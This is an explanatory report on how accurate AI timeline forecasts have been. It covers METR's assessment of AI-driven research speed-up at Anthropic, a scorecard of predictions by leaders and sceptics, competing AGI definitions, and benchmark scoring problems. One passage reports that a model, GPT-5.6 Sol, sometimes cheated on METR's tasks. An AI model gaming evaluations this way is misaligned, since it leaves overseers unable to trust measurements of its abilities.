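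| Present uplift | Where the number comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study published in February 2026 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its study's results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff survey's results are probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the AI Futures Project notes that the earlier figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was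 a geometric mean, so the two may not be quite comparable. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he became slightly more confident as a result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because one person guessed the inputs for all of them. The team also admits that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

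Kokotajlo's co-authors remained much less certain than he was. He gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead's 80% range extended to 2050, and Lifland's to 2070. Lifland chose later dates than the model produced to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and he was glad he had done the same with the *AI 2027* model.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. Until then, the team had not settled whether it was predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. It now forecasts how soon each milestone would arrive if companies went as fast as technically possible, so a government restriction or a voluntary pause could delay the milestones without proving the forecasts wrong.

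### METR's report on Anthropic

In November METR published evidence on how much AI was already speeding up AI research, the question that had caused the 2025 revision. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team had examined Anthropic's internal data. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

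METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the METR team held this view.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

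That confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

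Anthropic's technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders could not have found the whole change by following product launches. The unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more likely than a single jump.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

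In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them work about 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. The staff had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up each person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a computer to run it, and the result may be useless.

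#### The missing evidence

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where a missing passage mattered to its conclusions, but not what the passage contained.

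Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the report harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and news of fast progress could affect their price. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that it accepts free use of their models.

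Anthropic said in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Zvi quotes a stronger statement from Cotra, who now works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

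### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. At this milestone, which is more advanced than the Automated Coder, a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

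The team calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A rough check agrees: the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a total of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up research this much until five months later. Three months after the team had judged events slower than the scenario overall, events appeared to be ahead of it on AI's speed-up of research, the measure that matters most for what follows.

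Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in how fast people work, because research also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow when staff work faster. METR's estimate also contradicts the team's assumption in late 2025 that AI would help less with research, before coding was fully automatic, than it had previously expected. If METR is right, the team had moved its dates later for a reason that was already becoming false.

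To find a new date, the team kept only the simulated futures from its existing model that matched METR's estimate. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027. The median was later when the team also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to have been only 1.2-fold. This method keeps the structure of a model that had just failed badly and relies on the small share of its simulations that matched the estimate. The team looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

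Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates. One extends recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas are worth testing, and gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 even if progress does not accelerate further. Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's employees reported gives mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The team published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that they would change the main conclusion.

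### Replies from the unconvinced

Zvi agreed that dates should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argued that when progress is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the predicted date a long way, and that the measurements are noisy. He also doubted that the report contained much news, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. He thought anyone who made a large revision in November should have made most of it earlier.

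But some well-informed people had not expected it. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This is near the bottom of METR's range. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24. Greenblatt would then have been right, and the team would have had much less reason to change its dates. METR considered this possible, so the November revision depends on METR's central estimate being roughly correct.

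Lorica found METR's result significant but questioned how broadly it applies, because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A model can improve quickly at such tasks without getting much better at deciding which problem to work on. In September, the writer Ramez Naam had judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat, and flat results are hard to reconcile with rapid acceleration across the industry. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and was not confident.

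## How accurate have company leaders and prominent sceptics been?

Many widely publicised AI forecasts come from people who run AI companies or from their best-known critics. Few state a probability, so it is usually impossible to calculate a Brier score, but some name a result and a date that has now passed.

Todd thinks company leaders were the main group that expected too much too soon in the 18 months to October 2026, though they were only slightly off. His rule of thumb is that readers would have done pretty well by taking the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

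To test the rule, the table lists statements by three leaders (Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI) and two sceptics (Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks). Amodei's statements come from the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Marcus's come from Marcus (2025), *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, which also quotes Musk's from 2024. Brooks's come from his yearly scorecard, most recently Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

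| Who and when | Statement | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", probably | End of 2025 | Too fast |
| Altman, for 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too fast, except perhaps in programming |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of "the code" | June to September 2025 | Too fast |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may be" writing essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Too fast |
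| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence, perhaps in 2025 and otherwise "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not in 2025; second date still open |
| Marcus, start of 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus, start of 2025 | No system does more than four of ten listed tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus, start of 2025 | Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall | End of 2025 | Wrong |
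| Brooks, January 2018 | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, no earlier than 2023 | 2027 | Correct by his own grading |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Companies deploy conversational agents with long-term context | 2025 | Too fast by his own grading |

### Amodei on code

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks too but gave no date, so he did not predict the end of programming within a year.

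He also didn't specify whose code he meant. The natural reading is everyone's, because he described a world in which AI writes the code and was answering a question about employment. On that reading, the forecast clearly failed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic, up from almost none three years earlier.

The forecast was more accurate for Anthropic itself, but still too early. In the autumn of 2025 Amodei made a remark to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that journalists reasonably took to mean AI was already writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Seven months after the original forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) doubted that this was true. By January 2026 Anthropic was saying that Claude had written almost all of Claude Cowork, but one new product may not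 be typical of a company's code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a broader figure, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Merged code is code that programmers have accepted into the shared codebase, so the figure leaves out drafts and abandoned experiments. Anthropic measured this itself. The figure also doesn't show how much of the total work Claude did, because it doesn't count the decisions that Amodei said programmers would still have to make.

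Before February 2025, Claude's share had been in the low single digits. Amodei was therefore right to expect a very large change at his own company, and a forecast of little change would have been much less accurate. But he expected the share to reach 90% within six months, and after 14 months it was above 80%.

### Altman on agents and Musk on superhuman AI

Altman's forecast for 2025 is harder to judge because it set no threshold for "joining the workforce". Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, argues that it failed because no other kind of work got an equivalent of the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. In one of his examples, OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. But if doing real work in one occupation is enough, the programming agents may have fulfilled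 the forecast.

Altman has since admitted to a related mistake, saying on a podcast in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. In 2023 he had expected GPT-4 to threaten existing software companies almost immediately. He blamed the economy's inertia, saying that people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way. He was admitting that he had misjudged how quickly people would use AI, and he did not say that the technology had disappointed him.

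Musk became more confident as his date moved later. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would otherwise arrive in 2026 "for sure". The two terms may not mean quite the same thing, but if they do, his first guess was about to fail when he gave the later date.

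The leaders' other predicted dates for general AI have not yet arrived. Amodei said at Davos that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo also reports that Altman thinks AGI will probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI "within the next couple years", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

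Amodei attached a probability to one of his forecasts. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and do any remote job, within two to four years. If we take 75% as his estimate, his penalty under the Brier rule will be 0.06 if this happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

### Does Todd's rule fit?

All the leaders' forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, as Todd's rule implies. It is less clear whether they were only a little too early, partly because the rule's "six to 18 months" can be read in two ways. It could mean that a reader should multiply the forecast wait by up to three, or add up to a year to it. The two readings agree for a six-month forecast but not for longer ones. For Altman, the table below counts from the start of 2025.

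| Forecast | Latest date as stated | Wait tripled | One year added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of the code | September 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Amodei, essentially all of the code | March 2026 | March 2028 | March 2027 |
| Altman, agents in the workforce | December 2025 | December 2027 | December 2026 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any one human | December 2025 | April 2029 | December 2026 |

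The rule roughly fits Amodei's first forecast if it was only about Anthropic, where Claude's share had passed 80% by May 2026. It probably fails for the rest of the industry, where the share would have had to rise from 20–40% in January to 90% by September. The other three forecasts can't yet test the rule, because their extended deadlines have not passed on either reading. Musk's is also a slightly unfair test because he made it before the period that Todd reviewed.

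Amodei's view of his own record is close to Todd's. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction that code took. An error of that size matters little in a ten-year forecast, but a six-month forecast that was late by that much would take 18 to 30 months to come true.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unsigned scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include the forecasts Amodei, Altman and Musk made for 2025. But the ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and people who make loud predictions are probably wrong more often than people who make careful ones, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how often leaders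 are right in general.

### Marcus's lists and his bet

Marcus did much better by his own count, judging at the end of 2025 that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year had proved correct. However, in nine of the 17 he predicted that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or the lack of American regulation. Such things usually continue for another year, so predicting them correctly is weak evidence of skill. His prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 was also safe, since even Kokotajlo expected it later.

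Marcus's prediction about ten tasks was riskier. He had listed the tasks in two essays on what would count as AGI or as intelligence equal to that of leading humans, and he predicted that no system would manage more than four by the end of 2025. He later reported that none had, and *2025 in AI predictions* agreed.

Marcus's forecasts have been least accurate on AI companies' funding and valuations, and on mathematics. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round, but it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. At the start of 2025 he admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He then suggested, with medium confidence, that valuations could begin to fall that year. By August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, private-market prices valued OpenAI at about $883 billion and Anthropic at $1.12 trillion. In his list for 2026, he calls 2025 the year of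 the "peak bubble" but adds that valuations may rise before they fall, so a further rise would not contradict his forecast. In mathematics, he had dismissed Schmidt's forecast, which was apparently correct.

Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. A panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by then. Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can.

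We can infer more about Brundage's forecast than Marcus's from the odds they agreed. If *p* is the chance that AI does the eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Unless he has other reasons to bet, such as wanting a public test of his views, he should accept only if he thinks AI has at least that chance of success. Marcus could think AI had an 80% chance and still expect to gain on average. A win for Marcus would therefore show that Brundage was overconfident, but not that Marcus's forecast was accurate. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that estimate is almost two years old.

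Altman thinks AGI will probably arrive during Trump's second term, but Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that it will not. The two have not agreed on a definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who think AGI has already arrived have weakened the original definition.

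In the same post about *AI 2027*, Marcus took Kokotajlo's move to later dates as evidence that he himself had been right all along. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier within months, so the move to later dates was poor evidence for either side.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks made dated predictions about robots, AI, cars and space travel on 1 January 2018, and has promised to review them every year until 2050. He mostly predicted that an event wouldn't happen before a given year. He also predicted that some events would happen by a given year, and that a few wouldn't happen in his lifetime, by which he meant before 2050.

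In his latest review, Brooks closes seven more predictions, some of them 18 months early, and leaves 19 open. Two of the seven were about robots he predicted companies would not deploy before 2028: one kind that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and another that carries a parcel from a van into a house. He thinks he can already count both predictions as correct because nobody has convincingly demonstrated either kind of robot, even in a laboratory.

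A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year is wrong only if it happens before then, so the forecast is still correct if the event comes a century later. Brooks acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong". His record is therefore good evidence that he was right to reject other people's early dates, but weaker evidence that he could name the right ones. Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that he was a little too optimistic overall, although in 2018 many readers thought he was very pessimistic.

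He grades his own predictions, sometimes generously. He counts large language models as the "next big thing" he had predicted, while admitting that he had no idea what it would be. But he predicted something "beyond deep learning", and language models are a product of deep learning, so the prediction looks wrong as worded. He was stricter about conversational agents, marking himself too optimistic because today's models still lack the kind of lasting memory he had in mind, though many people would say that ChatGPT was close enough.

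Brooks has also added a grade called "hemming and hawing", for when a technology seems to arrive early but not in the form that people promised. He uses it for driverless taxis, for example, because people still help them remotely. The distinction can be fair, but it lets a forecaster redefine the event after seeing the result. In his latest review, however, he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers for one forecast, which made that forecast easier to prove wrong.

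None of his 2018 predictions were about mathematics, programming or exams, where many other forecasts proved too slow, so his success with robots doesn't show that sceptics were right about language models. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. That claim has no deadline, so it can't be included in the table. Even if a system that combined a language model with other methods reached human level, that might not settle whether he was right.

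### Press reports, interests and inside knowledge

Journalists made Amodei's forecast sound more certain than it was. Fortune (2025) changed "the code" to "all the code produced", and its photo caption said that what "may" happen in twelve months would happen. Entrepreneur reported that AI would write "every line of code within the next year". These reports explain why people remember a bolder claim than he made, but they don't excuse his 90% forecast, which he stated with little hedging. A later error could make his forecast look better, because in 2026 Fortune gave his deadline as six to nine months instead of three to six.

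Marcus argues that leaders give early dates because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can raise enormous sums if people believe AGI is imminent. The leaders' dates have tended to be too early, which fits this explanation but would also fit sincere optimism, since people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to start AI companies. Altman's admission in August is also hard to explain as salesmanship, because OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic and had reportedly delayed its sale of shares. One critic thought it was the worst possible time to make it.

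Sceptics have interests too. Marcus writes a newsletter, much of it about AI's failings, which had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025. Brooks has a robot company, Robust AI, and points out that its robots work without remote operators, while driverless taxis need them. Their incentives don't all favour scepticism, though. Marcus once sold an AI company to Uber, and Brooks would presumably gain if investors became more enthusiastic about robots. Neither man's interests show whether a particular forecast was reasonable.

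Inside knowledge explains more of the pattern. Amodei's forecast came closest at his own company, whose tools and staff he knew best. Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, did well at predicting how slowly household robots would improve. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, similarly credits the industry with correctly predicting that AI would get much better quickly, but sees little sign so far of the transformed world it also predicted. A company can know how good its model will be without knowing how soon other businesses will change the way they work. Amodei got the date wrong even for his own company, where he could see both the models and the programmers using them.

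## Why can so many predictions about AI not be scored?

Altman thinks AGI will probably arrive before the end of January 2029, and Marcus thinks it won't. When that date comes, they may still disagree about who was right, because they have not agreed on what AGI is. Other predictions start with clear criteria but become hard to score because the test they rely on goes out of use, its owner changes it, or different ways of running it give different results.

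### Three definitions of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory to divide human cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a system is AGI if it scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A system without that ability can't score above 90%.

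*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* essay by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), concludes that it does. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three levels of evidence they look for. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Leading language models already meet the first two levels, neither of which seems to require long-term memory. Updated versions of GPT-5 were among the leading models when the essay appeared, so the GPT-5 family meets this definition but not the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

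Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the framework places leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". But no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people have meant by AGI. Someone could therefore cite the framework to claim either that AGI exists or that it doesn't.

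Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. One of five kinds of definition supported the claim, three did not, and the fifth could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so someone else might get a different count.

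Forecasters who agreed on a definition would still disagree about dates. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions. The definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 has 33 authors, including both Marcus and Schmidt. Three months earlier, Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics a fantasy. A shared definition lets people who disagree find out later who was right.

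Someone who predicts AGI without defining it can decide when the prediction has come true. Earlier in 2026, Brockman expected AGI within a couple of years. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement included a definition, test or threshold. When Huang had said a few months before that AGI already existed, he was using a modest definition: according to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

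### Metaculus's four conditions

Metaculus tried to avoid this problem by writing detailed conditions for its question about "weakly general" AI. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, required a single system to meet all four conditions below. If people disagreed about whether it had, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would decide by majority vote.

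| Condition | Can people still test it? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Only by recreating a contest that has ended |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about ambiguous sentences | Yes, but a model may have seen the answers |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | The score, yes; the limit on training data, usually only by the developer |
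| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Yes |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for programs that imitate people in conversation. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the organisers last used the traditional format in 2018, and ended the contest after trying a very different one in 2019. In the traditional final, each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. If the judges could not tell a program from a person, each would have to guess, and the program would fool at least two of the four with a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. Even a perfect imitation would fail almost a third of the time, so it is unclear how it could pass "reliably", as the question requires. A program could also fail by showing knowledge that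 few people have, such as the exact population of Norway.

Metaculus had a separate question about the contest, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). It closed the question as "ambiguous" about a month after opening it, so no forecast on it could be scored.

Winograd schemas are puzzles like Terry Winograd's sentence about the councilmen, which Michie used as an example. The puzzles and old SAT papers still exist, but outsiders can't easily check whether a model was trained on the puzzles or on more than nine SAT exams, because AI companies use huge collections of text and rarely publish a full list of what is in them.

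The video game condition is easier to check. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so the 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that Go-Explore, a program specialised in exploring games, reached all 24 rooms in 62% of runs, with a median of 42 million frames in successful runs. That is about 194 hours, almost twice the limit, and the true figure is higher if the researchers counted only some of the frames. Go-Explore also couldn't meet the other three conditions, because it only plays games.

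In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met every condition except the video game, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT45 AI News List* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system. A newer model could probably do everything the older ones did, but somebody would still have to demonstrate it. People also disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what passing would show, according to Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026).

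The question was still open on Metaculus in mid-2026, when about 1,700 people had made forecasts. The crowd's predicted date has moved later since 2025, and it depends partly on when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests.

### Benchmarks that change and ratings that disappear

Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too highly to be told apart. Someone who forecasts a score five years ahead must also guess whether the test will still be in use.

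The people who run a benchmark can also change it. Errors affected 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and when Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, its hardest section shrank from 50 problems to 43. Anyone who had already forecast a score for the end of 2026 was thinking of the old version. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58% on that version. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but the same forecast could still be too low for the new version and too high for the old one. A question can specify the old version, but then it can be scored only if somebody keeps running it.

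In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Other people can still run the test, so forecasts about it can still be scored, but a higher result on it may no longer mean better programming.

OpenAI made one of the AI Digest survey's questions impossible to score when it stopped rating its models' persuasion risk. The cancellation is not evidence of whether AI became more persuasive. A question about an experiment by independent researchers would not have depended on OpenAI keeping its risk categories.

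OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks caused a different problem, because it could rise to "high" in two ways. A model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. But the second was enough, and the rating rose. This forecast can be scored, but the score doesn't show that the respondents' main argument was wrong.

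### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal without written instructions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. AGI Society explains that the lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from a version that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

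If someone had asked whether any system would score 90% by the end of 2026, the answer would depend on which harness counted. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the other may be closer to what customers get when they use OpenAI's own tools. Scores can also change dramatically depending on how the questions are phrased, according to Mollick, whom lennxa quotes in *On Jagged AGI*.

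METR had a larger problem in June 2026, when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on its tasks. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A third way of treating those attempts gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take AI about 18 months to cover if the horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster who predicted the trend perfectly could therefore seem wrong by a year and a half because of a scoring rule chosen after the forecast.

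### Do sceptics keep moving the goalposts?

People who work on AI often complain that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" for this reason. Chen and colleagues say it is dogmatic to keep predicting that AI will fail at whatever is just beyond its latest achievement. If sceptics can always change the test, nobody can show that their forecasts of progress were too slow.

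Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that people who say it has arrived have weakened the definition to high scores on particular tests.

It can also be reasonable to think less of a test after a machine passes it. The chess computer of 1997, for example, showed that great chess did not require general intelligence. Tests designed for people rely on human abilities tending to go together. A person who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that because AI has different strengths and weaknesses from people, even the phrase "AI that can match humans at most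 tasks" leaves room to argue about which tasks and which humans.

The fairest way to distinguish a good reason from an excuse is to ask sceptics in advance what would change their minds. Marcus committed to an answer when he made his bet with Brundage. He loses if AI does enough of the ten tasks, even if he later decides they were easier than he had thought. People can still debate what the result shows about intelligence after they have scored the forecast.

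### Rewriting a vague prediction

The prediction "AI will transform software work by 2028" doesn't specify whose work will change, how much it will change, or whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028. The table gives one way to make it precise.

| Part | Precise version |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of professional software developers in the United States who say that AI wrote most of the code they delivered in the previous month |
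| Threshold | At least 75% |
| Date | A survey of at least 1,000 randomly chosen developers in October 2028 |
| Judge | Three researchers with no financial interest in AI companies, whom the organisers name before anyone makes a forecast |
| Fallback | If the survey fails, the judges use the most similar independent survey from 2028; if they find none by June 2029, they cancel the question |

The organisers would pay for the survey themselves, so no AI company could end the question by changing a benchmark or a rating.

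But the new question leaves out much of what "transform" might mean. AI could write most of the code while developers' jobs stayed much the same, because they already spent most of their time deciding what to build. Companies could also dismiss half their developers, and the survey would reach only those who remained. A result of 74% would count as "no", although the world would be almost the same as with a result of 75%. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives a more extreme example of how a precise definition can lose meaning, in which someone who defines happiness as the number of times a person smiles each day understands it less well than someone with a looser idea of it.

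The organisers could recover some of the prediction's meaning by also asking how many developers are employed, what they are paid, and how long companies take to release new software. This is close to Narayanan's idea of judging a worldview by a collection of indicators. The person who made the prediction should agree beforehand that the questions capture what she meant. Otherwise, if the answers go against her, she can say she was talking about something else.

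## Why have forecasts of test scores so often been too low?

The proposed explanations for these low forecasts have different implications for whether future forecasts will also be too low. Forecasters can correct an arithmetic mistake once they notice it, but a new training method can surprise them at any time.

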